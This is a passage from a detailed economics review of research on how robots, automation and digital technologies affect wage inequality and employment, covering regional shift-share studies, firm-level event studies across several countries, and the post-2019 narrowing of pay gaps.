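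Mishel and Bivens attribute 55 per cent of this gap to unemployment that policymakers let run too high, the erosion of collective bargaining, and a form of globalisation that favoured companies. They attribute another 20 per cent to weaker overtime rules, misclassification of employees, non-compete clauses, outsourcing, and pressure from dominant buyers. For the lowest-paid workers, they mostly blame unemployment and a minimum wage that lagged behind prices. They find that, for at least 25 years, automation did nothing to hold down median pay.

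Mishel and Bivens explain 75 per cent of the gap between median pay and productivity, while Acemoglu and Restrepo explain 52 per cent of the gap between groups of workers. Because these are shares of different gaps, they can add up to more than 100 per cent without contradiction. Mishel and Bivens also add together estimates for many separate factors, which risks counting a loss twice. For example, when cheap imports close a unionised plant, the same loss could be counted under both globalisation and the decline of bargaining.

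EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* argues against automation as an explanation for wage inequality, and its strongest point concerns timing. The wage gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew by 0.76 log points a year before 2000 and 1.00 after, while growth in the college premium fell from 1.00 log point a year to 0.13. If technology widened pay gaps by raising the reward for a degree, the two should have moved together. Roughly 60 per cent of the rise in inequality also took place among people with the same level of education. Investment in technology also slowed over these years. Annual growth fell from 15.6 per cent between 1995 and 2002 to 4.8 per cent between 2007 and 2016 for computer hardware, and from 16.3 to 4.2 per cent for software.

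EPI published these arguments a month before Acemoglu and Restrepo's working paper, in response to the theories of job polarisation and the race between education and technology. Some of the arguments do not apply to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. EPI treats slow productivity growth as a sign that little automation took place, but so-so automation can displace many people and add almost nothing to output. EPI's college premium also leaves out people with postgraduate degrees, whom Acemoglu and Restrepo group separately, so some of the widening in the upper half of the wage distribution may still reflect differences between groups.

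In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, automation compresses pay within the groups it affects, so it cannot explain growing gaps between graduates who do similar work. Group averages also do not explain wage growth at the very top. According to Mishel and Bivens, annual wages rose by 160 per cent for the top 1 per cent between 1979 and 2019, against 26 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent. The slowdown in investment is harder to dismiss as an objection than the slowdown in productivity, because firms have to invest in order to automate.

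In their main estimates, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the change from 1980 to 2016 as a whole, which cannot show when in that period it happened. When they split the period, they found some signs that the loss of rents was larger early on, as one would expect if firms automated the most overpaid work first. Their estimate is therefore compatible with EPI's chronology if most of the damage came before 2000.

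### The rise between industries and firms

Jae Song and co-authors split inequality by employer instead of by type of worker. Using American earnings records for 1978 to 2013, they found that about two-thirds of the rise in inequality took place between firms and one-third within them. The rise between firms came mainly from high earners increasingly working for high-paying firms and alongside other high earners, rather than from firms changing how much they paid identical workers.

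Equitable Growth's *The roles of firms and pay decisions in rising U.S. income inequality* reports that gaps between firms accounted for 87 per cent of the rise in inequality among workers at firms with fewer than 10,000 employees. At larger firms, about half of the rise occurred within firms, as earnings fell in the lower half of the pay scale and rose quickly for top managers.

Most of the growth in pay gaps between firms is growth in gaps between industries. Haltiwanger, Hyatt and Spletzer (2024), in *Rising Top, Falling Bottom*, found that growing gaps between industries account for most of the rise in American earnings inequality from 1996 to 2018. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, the same researchers used records from 18 states and found that 30 of 301 industries account for nearly all of the growth in these gaps. Some are high-paying technology industries such as software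 publishing, where high earners gathered and the industry's pay advantage grew. Others are low-paying industries such as restaurants, which took on more people at lower relative pay and account for about a tenth of the whole rise in inequality.

These results are consistent with uneven digitalisation, with pay rising faster at software firms while displaced workers crowd into restaurant jobs. They could also arise without new technology. If a bank replaces its cleaners with a contractor, the same people may do the same work, but a pay gap that was within one firm is now between two industries. A split by industry shows where inequality rose but doesn't identify the cause. It also uses earnings rather than hourly wages, so shorter hours in restaurants would count as lower pay.

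*Industry Contribution to U.S. Wage Inequality* (Dionisi, 2025) uses technology to help explain pay differences between American industries from 2003 to 2022. In its model, industries differ in how easily they can replace routine workers with nonroutine ones and in how closely computers complement nonroutine work. With these differences, the model reproduces 94 per cent of the pay dispersion between industries. When Dionisi made substitution equally easy everywhere, changes in the amounts of capital, labour and productivity explained only 6 to 15 per cent. Most of the effect came from how industries reorganised tasks between workers, and much less from how much equipment they bought. Allowing employers to pay workers less than the value of what they produce hardly changed the results.

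If Dionisi is right, uneven digitalisation between sectors is central to American inequality, and the average pace of digitalisation matters far less. But he estimates the substitution parameters partly from industries' labour shares, so anything else that lowered the labour share in one industry but not another, such as a merger wave, can be mistaken for the effect of technology. The 94 per cent figure measures how well a flexible model fits the gaps between industries. It does not rule out other causes or cover inequality within industries.

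### Job polarisation in America and Europe

In the 1980s, pay gaps widened along the whole wage scale. In the 1990s, the gap between the middle and the bottom stopped growing while the top kept pulling away. The theory of a race between education and technology had trouble explaining this change, and job polarisation became the favoured explanation. If computers replaced bookkeepers and machine operators but not cleaners and managers, both 1990s trends would follow.

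American employment polarised over the four decades to 2018 as a whole, but EPI points out that a chart by David Autor, a leading proponent of the polarisation thesis, showed no polarisation between 1999 and 2007. Autor later acknowledged that growth in the best-paid occupations had slowed markedly and that the U-shaped pattern of job growth had come to look like "a downward ramp". Most of the new jobs were in low-paid occupations. A shortage of workers for abstract, high-paid jobs can hardly explain why top wages kept pulling away from middle wages in years when those jobs were growing slowly.

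EPI adds that occupations that gained employment in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s did not see their relative pay rise. It concludes that shifts between occupations provide no information about wages, which is too strong. In Autor and Thompson's work on expertise, automation left fewer accounting clerks, who were better paid, and more inventory clerks, who were worse paid. Across many occupations, such opposite cases can cancel out and hide a large effect.

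In Europe, researchers disagree about whether polarisation was ever the normal pattern. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons reported in 2009 that jobs had grown at both ends of the pay scale in most of the 16 European countries they examined. In a later synthesis for the Joint Research Centre, Fernández-Macías and colleagues find that patterns vary widely across countries, regions and periods, but that the most common in recent decades is upgrading, in which most of the growth is in better jobs. They attribute upgrading mainly to the expansion of services, especially public services, and to a lesser extent to women's growing participation in paid work. Women's employment has also been upgrading, though it is more polarised than men's.

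When a government hires more teachers and doctors, the share of good jobs rises regardless of how computers affect factories. A country's mix of jobs can therefore improve even while automation destroys much of its mid-paid work, so the overall shape of employment is a poor test of what technology has done.

National averages also hide regional gaps and can miss local decline. Fernández-Macías and colleagues found that highly skilled jobs are concentrated in capital regions, while peripheral regions have more low-skilled work and the job structure in some has downgraded. Counts of jobs by occupation also miss changes in the work itself. The Centre's researchers found that employment was shifting away from routine occupations while many professional jobs were becoming more routine, as digital systems standardised the work.

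Neither account of Europe contradicts Acemoglu and Restrepo's, which requires only that some groups of workers lose more tasks than others. Those groups may be in the middle of the job scale, lower down or spread unevenly, so the middle does not have to shrink.

### The narrowing of pay gaps after 2019

Soon after the pandemic, American pay gaps narrowed faster than they had widened. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew called this an unexpected compression in a 2023 paper. Pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, the college premium fell, and the narrowing undid roughly a third of the rise in the 90/10 gap since 1980. At the average pace of the previous four decades, a rise of that size had taken about thirteen years.

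The gains went mainly to young workers without a degree. Employers were short of staff, and these workers left their jobs more often for ones that paid better. Autor, Dube and McGrew interpret this as increased competition between employers. A restaurant can pay its cooks less than they are worth when they have few other offers, but it loses that power when a nearby warehouse is hiring.

Nothing suggests that automation became less harmful to low-paid workers in those three years. Firms kept buying software and robots, so the wage compression must have had another cause, and it shows that the state of the labour market can change pay gaps by as much as a decade of technological change. It fits the claim by Mishel and Bivens, made before most of the compression took place, that high unemployment had held down pay at the bottom. It is hard to reconcile with the view that the college premium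 simply measures how far technology has raised demand for graduates, because neither that demand nor the supply of graduates could plausibly have changed so much so quickly.

The episode casts less doubt on the estimates for 1980 to 2016. A man who lost a $22 plant job to a robot and took a $15 job in a shop may have earned $18 by 2022, still less than the plant would have paid him. Employer power and automation may also reinforce each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that an employer who must raise everyone's wage to attract one more worker has a reason to hire too few people and automate too much. On that view, a tight labour market raises pay and weakens one motive for automation, although higher wages also make machines cheaper relative to workers.

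Wage compression had reversed by 2025, when the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed pay growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter, the opposite of 2022. Hiring had cooled by then, which supports the view that labour shortages had caused the compression. Pay gaps since late 2022 have therefore moved for reasons unrelated to generative AI, so a rise or fall in the college premium over these years is weak evidence about AI's effects.

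## Comparisons between regions with more and less automation

Economists compare regions within one country because automation reaches some regions far more than others, while a recession or a labour shortage affects most of them at about the same time. The comparison removes the effects of changes common to all the regions. The American studies use commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. Nobody counts the robots in each zone, so researchers estimate the number from the zone's industries.

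### How researchers estimate a region's exposure

The usual method is the shift-share design. The researcher first records each industry's share of the region's jobs in a year before the technology spread. The next step is to find how many robots each industry added per thousand workers, nationally or abroad. The region's exposure is then

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (industry's rise in robots per thousand workers)

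The table shows two hypothetical regions.

| Industry | Rise in robots per thousand workers | Share of jobs, region A | Share of jobs, region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 20% | 2% |
| Food | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0 | 70% | 88% |

Region A's exposure is 0.20 × 100 + 0.10 × 10 = 21 robots per thousand workers, and region B's is 0.02 × 100 + 0.10 × 10 = 3, a difference of 18. If employment then grows by 3.6 percentage points less in A than in B, each additional robot per thousand workers is associated with 3.6 ÷ 18 = 0.2 points less growth. In practice, researchers fit this relationship across hundreds of regions and control for differences such as the age and education of the workforce.

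A region's exposure to robots is a prediction, because the calculation assumes, for example, that the region's car plants bought robots at the car industry's average pace. The calculation uses each industry's share of the region's jobs in an early year, because robots may have changed the later shares.

### When the comparison shows cause and effect

The result is causal only if nothing else affected the same regions in proportion to their exposure to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, describe two ways this could fail. American carmakers might buy robots because unions have pushed up wages, and the higher wages could reduce employment even without robots. A local recession in Detroit could also reduce employment and change how many robots carmakers buy.

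To avoid both problems, they used only the part of American adoption that they could predict from adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Local events in the United States, such as a pay dispute in Michigan, do not lead Swedish factories to buy robots. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its adoption might have little relevance to American industry.

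Using data on foreign robot adoption does not rule out the effects of shocks that hit an industry everywhere. Cheap Chinese imports, for example, could push factories in Europe and America to automate and to cut staff. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no strong link between an industry's use of robots and its exposure to Chinese or Mexican imports, and controlling for these imports did not change their results. They also checked that the zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990. Neither check rules out an unmeasured shock that began after 1990.

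The number of industries matters as well as the number of regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 commuting zones but only 19 industries, and the car industry had 38 per cent of the robots. Their results did not depend on the car industry, but a study like this could amount to a comparison of car towns with other places. Regions with similar industries also tend to do well or badly at the same time, so the usual margins of error are too small. Later studies use a correction that often makes the margins much wider.

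### Fewer jobs in the American regions with more robots

American industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1990 and 2007 robots lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points in a commuting zone with average exposure, compared with a zone with none. This is a loss of about six jobs per robot. They estimate that average wages fell by 0.77 per cent on the same comparison.

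In the working-paper version of *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) found that robots reduced employment most in manufacturing, particularly in assembly and other routine manual work. Employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, since factory workers who lose their wages spend less locally. The losses were largest for workers without a college education and larger for men than for women. No education group or occupation gained enough jobs to make up for these losses.

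Migration could make these estimates too small. If an unemployed machinist leaves Detroit, the share of Detroit's population in work rises even though nobody there has found a job. The machinist may also compete for work in the less exposed comparison zone, lowering pay or employment there and narrowing the gap between the two zones.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses in zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or in capital equipment generally. This fits their task model, in which machines that take over workers' tasks can reduce demand for labour, while better tools raise it.

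### The gains that a regional comparison leaves out

Comparing regions shows the gap between their changes in employment, but not the change in national employment. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size. Automation reduces employment in the exposed region by 2 per cent relative to the other, while cheaper goods raise employment by 1 per cent in both. Employment then falls by 1 per cent in the exposed region and rises by 1 per cent in the other, so the gap is 2 points and national employment is unchanged. The gap would be the same if cheaper goods created no jobs (−2 and 0) or raised employment by 3 per cent (+1 and +3), but national employment would fall by 1 per cent in the first case and rise by 2 per cent in the second.

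Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national effect of robots using a model of trade between commuting zones, in which robots in one zone make goods cheaper for buyers in all the others and people elsewhere receive part of the profits. With these gains included, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is a loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot, a little over half the local estimate.

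The national figure is much less certain than the local one. In the 2017 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo reported almost the same local loss (0.37 points), but their preferred national estimate was 0.34 points. It fell to 0.18 when they counted only losses in the industries that used the most robots. The national estimate therefore depends heavily on which local losses researchers count and on what the model assumes about trade and cost savings.

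### In Germany, new service jobs offset the factory losses

Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers in the average county over that period. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 more in the rest of the economy, so total employment hardly changed.

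Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, which include IT, cleaning and security firms that work for other companies. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very few. This suggests that the demand came from local firms rather than from workers with more money to spend. Some of the increase may also reflect outsourcing, which reclassifies a car plant's cleaning job as a service job without creating new work.

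With the wider margins of error, the factory loss and the service gain are each only about 1.6 times their standard error, below the usual threshold of 2. The finding on total employment is firmer. The estimate is a gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, with a margin of error narrow enough to make a loss as large as the American one, six jobs per robot, very unlikely.

Social security records also show where people working in 2014 had been in 1994. The table breaks down the change in each sector's employment for each additional robot per thousand workers.

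| Position in 1994 | Effect on manufacturing jobs, 2014 | Effect on other jobs, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sector, same plant | +0.17% | −0.05% |
| Same sector, different plant | −0.25% | −0.04% |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25% | +0.57% |
| Same region, other sector | −0.05% | −0.02% |
| Employed in another region | 0.00% | +0.21% |
| Not employed | −0.09% | +0.05% |
| All workers | −0.47% | +0.72% |

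Existing factory workers became more likely to stay at their original plant. Three-quarters of this extra employment was in a different occupation from the one they held in 1994, and the new occupations were on average better paid and less routine. Workers who left found it harder to get a job at another factory.

Young people bore much of the adjustment because factories hired fewer of them. Many started in services instead, rather than losing an existing job. More of them also went to university. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a degree rose by 0.11 percentage points and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09. A drop in arrivals from other regions explains almost none of the factory job losses, although the growing service sector attracted workers from elsewhere.

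Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, when they were aged 22 to 44. They compared a worker in an industry that added 26 robots per thousand workers over the next twenty years with one in an industry that added 5.5. The more exposed worker earned less in total over those years, by about 9 per cent of one year's pay, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among machine operators, however, the more exposed worker lost 41 per cent of a year's pay, or about 2 per cent a year. Managers, engineers and scientists gained slightly, if at all.

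Education mattered less than occupation. Workers with a completed apprenticeship and workers with no qualification lost about the same, and graduates gained, though the margins of error were wide. Dauth and colleagues conclude that robots mostly widened gaps between similar factory workers who managed to stay at their plant and those who did not.

They also found that robots reduced factory employment less where more workers belonged to unions. For each additional robot per thousand workers, manufacturing employment fell by 0.26 per cent in counties with above-median union membership and 0.75 per cent in the others. This could help explain why Germany did better than the United States. But the two estimates are too imprecise to show a clear difference, and heavily unionised counties may have differed in other ways. Carmaking may be another reason for Germany's better result, since robots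 in the car industry accounted for the gains in services. Germany exports many cars, so lower costs could raise sales, and therefore demand for other work, more than in an industry that sells mainly at home.

### Digital tools raised employment, mostly for graduates

Robots are only one part of digitalisation. Prytkova and Petit (2025), in *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, studied 40 technologies, from 3D printing and online shopping to cloud computing and machine learning, in 741 American commuting zones between 2012 and 2019. They compared the text of patents with official descriptions of industries instead of counting machines. An industry scores high if many well-cited patents describe functions it performs. They combined these scores with each zone's industry mix in 2010.

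Employment rose more in the exposed zones. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the share of the population in work by 0.67 percentage points, or about 1.1 per cent. The gains were similar for men and women but differed sharply by age and education.

| Group | Change in the group's employment, as a share of the whole population | Change relative to the group's 2012 level |
|---|---|---|
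| Aged 16–19 | +0.15 points | +7.0% |
| Aged 20–24 | +0.12 | +2.0% |
| Aged 25–44 | −0.45 | −1.7% |
| Aged 45–54 | +0.43 | +3.0% |
| Aged 55–64 | +0.38 | +4.0% |
| No high-school diploma | −0.05 | −1.1% |
| High-school diploma | −0.16 | −1.3% |
| Some college | +0.22 | +1.4% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.35 | +2.1% |

The education figures cover people aged 25 to 64. Median earnings also rose in the more exposed zones. They rose most for workers whose highest qualification ranged from a high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree, and did not rise measurably for those without a diploma.

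Some of the losses in the table may not be job losses. Prytkova and Petit divide each group's workers by the whole population of the zone, so a group's figure also changes when people move. Suppose a zone has 100 residents, 12 of whom have a high-school diploma and a job. If ten university graduates move in, the group's figure falls from 12 to 10.9 per cent even though all 12 still have their jobs. San Francisco, New York and Boston are among the most exposed zones, and all three attract graduates. The same problem affects the result for people aged 25 to 44, whose share of a zone's population can fall as that population ages.

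The design is also weaker than in the robot studies. The scores measure how relevant a technology is to an industry, whether or not any firm has bought it. To rule out American influences, Prytkova and Petit recalculated exposure without American patents, but the new measure has a 0.99 correlation with the old one, so this removes very little. They used only 20 broad sectors, and because a few employ most people, the effective number is closer to 13.

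The overall gain also depends on how much weight large cities receive. Prytkova and Petit weighted zones by population. When they counted every zone equally, the gain disappeared (−0.04 points), though it returned when they dropped the least populated tenth of zones. Large cities recovered from the financial crisis during these years for many reasons, and the controls for population, education and state may not capture all of them.

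A Norwegian study avoids some of these problems because it does not rely on industry mix. In the late 1990s the government adopted a plan to bring broadband to the whole country, but because of limited funds, mountains and fjords, broadband reached some municipalities years before others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used this staggered timing to study wages and employment between 2001 and 2007. They compared changes within each municipality as broadband became available with changes over the same years in places where availability grew more slowly.

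Comparing municipalities that got broadband at different times reveals its effect on pay only if the timing was unrelated to other local trends in pay. Akerman and colleagues found that the timing had little to do with a municipality's industries, skills or earlier wage growth, although cities got broadband sooner until 2002. Their results barely changed when they left out the big cities.

When broadband availability rose by 10 percentage points, graduates' hourly wages rose by about 0.2 per cent and their employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The wages of workers who had not finished high school fell by about 0.1 per cent, and their employment did not change significantly. By 2007 graduates earned about 1.8 per cent more than they would have without the expansion of broadband. Workers without a degree earned about 0.6 per cent less, but this loss was not statistically significant.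 Broadband therefore widened the college premium, mostly by raising graduates' pay.

Akerman and colleagues attribute this to the tasks workers do, since broadband helped people who did analytical work and replaced some routine work. The same pattern appeared in industries that sell on world markets, where local customers' new internet habits could not have caused it. It also held when they compared 46 larger regions instead of 428 municipalities, so commuting between neighbouring towns does not explain it.

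Both studies find that digital tools favour graduates, but the losses were in pay in Norway and in employment in the United States. The Norwegian study gives more reliable evidence of cause, because delays in laying cable are less likely than a city's industry mix to coincide with other causes of growth. But it too leaves out any effect that broadband had on the whole country at once.

### From factory regions to office cities

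The regions most exposed to robots make cars. In Germany they are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. Exposure to digital technologies follows a different pattern. Prytkova and Petit found that in the United States it is high in New York, Boston, San Francisco, Seattle and Los Angeles, and lowest in rural areas of Wyoming, Montana and the Deep South.

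Generative AI is likely to follow the second map more closely than the first. Firms in information, finance and professional services use it most, and many of them are in large cities. Exposure has therefore shifted geographically without fully reversing. Detroit is also among the zones most exposed to digital technologies, because manufacturing is highly exposed to them. Clerical jobs, which are highly exposed to generative AI, are spread fairly evenly across the country.

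In Prytkova and Petit's data, the most exposed cities generally gained employment, so high exposure does not mean that a city will lose jobs. Their results for separate groups of technologies are more mixed. Graduates' employment fell in zones more exposed to digital services such as cloud computing and workflow software. In the group that includes machine learning, the age pattern reversed, with gains for people aged 25 to 44 and losses for those aged 45 to 54. But because they tested nine groups of technologies on fourteen measures of employment, about six of the 126 estimates would look significant by chance.

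The four studies cannot show whether job losses have also moved from factory regions to office cities, because their data end before generative AI came into wide use in late 2022. The shift-share design will probably work less well for generative AI than it did for robots. Software and consulting firms may have cut hiring after the pandemic for reasons other than AI, and those cuts would fall in the same cities that are most exposed to AI. Using adoption data from other countries would not solve this problem if firms there adopted the same tools and cut hiring at the same time.

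Comparisons between regions are also less able to detect the effects of automating office work, because office work is spread evenly across regions. Robot exposure in German counties ranged from about 1 additional robot per thousand workers at the 10th percentile to 8.5 at the 90th, which gave researchers a large contrast to study. If AI eliminated 2 per cent of clerical jobs in every region, the national loss would be large, but a comparison between regions would show no effect.

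## Firm and worker records: who loses when an employer automates

Regional studies infer automation from a region's mix of industries, so they cannot distinguish a car plant that bought robots from one that did not. Researchers can identify which firms automated from tax, customs and survey records. In several European countries, they have linked records of what each firm bought to records of what it paid each worker, which lets them follow the same people for years before and after their employer automated.

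### How an event study works

Firms tend to automate in bursts. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, found that about 70 per cent of the Danish manufacturers that imported industrial robots did so in a single year. Researchers can therefore compare a worker's pay or a firm's headcount before and after the burst. But pay also changes with age, prices and the business cycle, so they subtract the change over the same years at similar firms that had not yet automated. Economists call this method an event study.

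Suppose a worker earns 40,000 euros in the year before the employer automates and 41,400 euros five years later. Over the same period, a similar worker at a firm that has not automated goes from 40,000 to 42,600 euros. The first worker's pay has risen, but the estimated effect of automation is 1,400 − 2,600 = −1,200 euros, a loss of 3 per cent of the original pay. The estimate is right only if the two workers' pay would have grown equally without automation. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can at least check whether pay moved in parallel before the firm automated.

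It is hard to choose the right firms to compare with those that automate. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch firms that automated between 2000 and 2016 increased their staff about 2 percentage points a year faster than firms that did not, but automation may not have caused the difference. When they looked only at firms that automated at some point, employment grew more slowly or even shrank after a firm automated.

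### Dutch workers at firms that automated

Bessen and colleagues measured automation from the entry in firms' accounts for automation services bought from specialist suppliers. The entry covers much more than factory robots, including warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service. They counted a firm as automating in a year when its spending on these services, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times its usual level. Of the 35,567 firms outside finance in their data, 10,422 had at least one such year.

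An earlier version of *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* followed workers who had been at an automating firm for at least three years. It compared them with workers on similar pay, in the same sector and year, whose employers automated at least five years later. Workers at the automating firms lost about 1 per cent of their previous annual earnings in the year their employer automated, and the loss grew to 3 per cent in the fifth year. Over five years, the average worker lost about 10 per cent of one year's earnings, or 4,000 euros. The published version (2025) puts this total at 9 per cent.

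The automating firms did not dismiss large numbers of people at once. In the fifth year, 12.5 per cent of their remaining workers left, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without a job than the comparison group, which averaged 82 days. Benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of the lost earnings. The early retirement rate in the fifth year was about 2.0 per cent at automating firms and 1.7 per cent in the comparison group.

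Bessen and colleagues found no clear effect on daily pay among people in work, and attribute the 10 per cent loss of earnings to lost days. But the 13 days lost are only about 4 per cent of a year, so they cannot explain the whole loss unless better-paid workers lost more days. Part of the loss may therefore come from a fall in daily pay too small for the study to detect.

The average loss of 10 per cent of a year's pay probably reflects large losses for a minority of workers rather than a small loss for everyone, because most people stayed in their jobs at the usual daily rate. Losses seem to have been larger for older workers, for people paid less than others of their age, and at smaller firms, though many of these differences are imprecisely estimated. In the published version, losses were also larger for workers with a middle level of education.

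People hired less than three years before the purchase lost nothing on average. They may have adapted more easily, or firms may have hired them with the new technology in mind. A change of management could explain some of the losses, since they were somewhat smaller when Bessen and colleagues left out firms with a recent newcomer among their top earners.

Bessen and colleagues ran the same analysis on sudden increases in computer spending and found no loss of earnings or rise in departures. The harm to existing staff therefore came from automation rather than from digitalisation in general, which matches the regional evidence from the United States.

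### Why firms that buy robots often grow

Studies in several countries find that firms that buy robots add jobs. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) provides the evidence for France, and *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) provides it for Spain. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) identified Dutch adopters from customs and trade records of robot imports. In the United States, *Robots and Work* compared manufacturing plants with others in the same industry and labour market. The table shows how adopters changed relative to other firms.

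| Country and period | Firms that adopted robots | Output | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2015 | 598 of 55,390 | +20% | +10.9% (hours) | −4.3 points |
| Spain, 1990–2016 | Part of a sample of about 5,500 | +20 to 25% within four years | +10% | −5 to −7 points (labour costs as a share of output) |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | 218 of 46,914 | +15% | +4.3% (hours) | −4.6 points |
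| United States, 2010–2022 | Manufacturing plants | not given | +15% | not given |

In the three European countries, output grew much faster than employment, so workers' share of firms' income fell even as the firms hired. The French firms raised hourly wages by only about 1 per cent, and average wages at the Spanish adopters did not change, according to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*.

Some of the growth may have started before the firms adopted robots. Spanish adopters were already larger and more productive than other firms, and more likely to export. A firm that wins a big foreign order may buy robots and hire people in the same year, and someone making a simple comparison would attribute the hiring to the robots. To reduce this problem, Koch and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters before adoption. The correction covers only characteristics in their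 data, so it could miss the new order.

### Gains at one firm and losses at its rivals

A firm can add jobs by automating while its industry loses them, because the firm takes sales from its rivals. Suppose firms A and B both employ 100 people, with each worker making 10 units. Firm A buys robots that raise output per worker to 12.5 units, and cuts its price. The lower price wins customers from firm B and slightly raises total sales.

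| | Units sold before | Workers before | Units sold after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (buys robots) | 1,000 | 100 | 1,400 | 112 |
| Firm B (does not) | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 70 |
| Industry | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 182 |

Firm A has 12 more workers, but the industry has 18 fewer. An event study that used firm B as the comparison would estimate that robots raised employment at firm A by 42 per cent, because it would add B's losses to A's gains. Industry employment would have stayed at 200 only if firm B had still sold 880 units, and total sales would then have grown by 14 per cent instead of 5.

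In France, Acemoglu and colleagues measured how far each firm's products competed with those of robot adopters. When adopters' share of a firm's markets rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent. Only about 1 per cent of French manufacturers adopted robots, but they employed a fifth of the manufacturing workforce. Over the period, robot adoption reduced employment in the average industry by about 3.2 per cent, the net effect of a 0.7 per cent gain from adopters and a 3.9 per cent loss from their rivals.

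The adopters' contribution looks small beside the 10.9 per cent in the first table, partly because that figure counts every firm equally and small adopters grew most. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by size and allowed for competition, adopters grew by about 3.5 per cent, and a fifth of that gives their contribution of 0.7 per cent.

The French estimate suggests that a 10-point rise in competition could plausibly reduce rivals' employment by anywhere from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent, so the loss to the industry could be close to zero. *Robots and Work* found that gains at adopting plants in the United States roughly cancelled out losses at others. The French calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

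Competitors of automating firms lose work in the other countries too. Koch and colleagues estimate that Spanish firms without robots lose 10 per cent of their jobs, and are more likely to close, when adopters' share of industry sales rises from zero to half. Dutch firms without robots cut hours by 6 per cent for each standard deviation increase in adoption by competitors. If adopters export a lot, some of the lost jobs will be abroad, where national records do not show them.

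Uneven adoption creates gaps between workers with the same skills. Large firms buy most of the robots. In France, 13 per cent of firms in the top 1 per cent of their industry by sales adopted them, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth. A welder at a small firm can lose their job because another firm installed robots.

### Technicians gain and production workers lose

Total employment at an adopting firm can also hide changes in who works there. Humlum paired 454 Danish robot adopters with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and a similar share of their wage bill going to line workers over the previous three years. Four years after adoption, the adopters' sales were about 20 per cent higher and their total wage bill 8 per cent higher. They spent about 20 per cent less on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, and about 30 per cent more on engineers, researchers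 and skilled technicians.

In the Netherlands, Acemoglu and colleagues found that after a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4 per cent for manual workers in routine jobs, whose tasks robots can do, and rose by 3.4 per cent for other workers. These figures partly reflect differences in whom firms employ, because adopters already had people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots do not do. When the researchers compared each worker only with the same person in other years, the loss shrank to 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent, narrowing the gap from 8.8 percentage points to 2.5.

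The smaller figures are better evidence of how robots affect an individual worker's wage, but they leave out the wages of people who lost their jobs. Workers in routine manual jobs were also less likely to stay employed after their firm adopted robots, and they worked fewer hours.

Studies disagree about which workers lose when an employer automates. Koch and colleagues found no job losses in Spain for any type of worker, including the low-skilled. In France, Acemoglu and colleagues found that production workers' share of jobs fell by 1.6 percentage points at firms that adopted robots, but *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a paper on Portuguese firms, notes that other studies report gains for production workers. In Germany, Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, found no job losses for any occupation or age group at plants that adopted robots,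 but they did find a sharp rise in turnover among low-skilled workers, since many individuals can leave a plant while its headcount stays the same.

The studies also measure different things. Bessen and colleagues measured spending on many kinds of automation in shops, offices and warehouses, where the jobs at risk may require more schooling than those on an assembly line. That may be why they found the largest losses among workers with mid-level education, while the Dutch robot study found losses among the least educated.

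### Finnish firms bought machines to make new products

Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, compared Finnish manufacturers that received a subsidy for investing in technology with similar firms that did not. The subsidy sharply increased investment, which raised employment at the subsidised firms but left their share of highly skilled workers about the same.

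Hirvonen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing process change from product change. Process change means making the same thing more cheaply, as when a factory that makes a million identical brackets installs a welding robot and needs fewer welders. Product change means making something new. A factory that makes small batches of specialised parts can use a better machine to accept orders it used to turn down, and it still needs people to set up and run each batch. Many Finnish manufacturers specialise in flexible, high-value production, according to Etla's policy brief on the study, and they bought technology mainly to make new products and improve quality and reliability.

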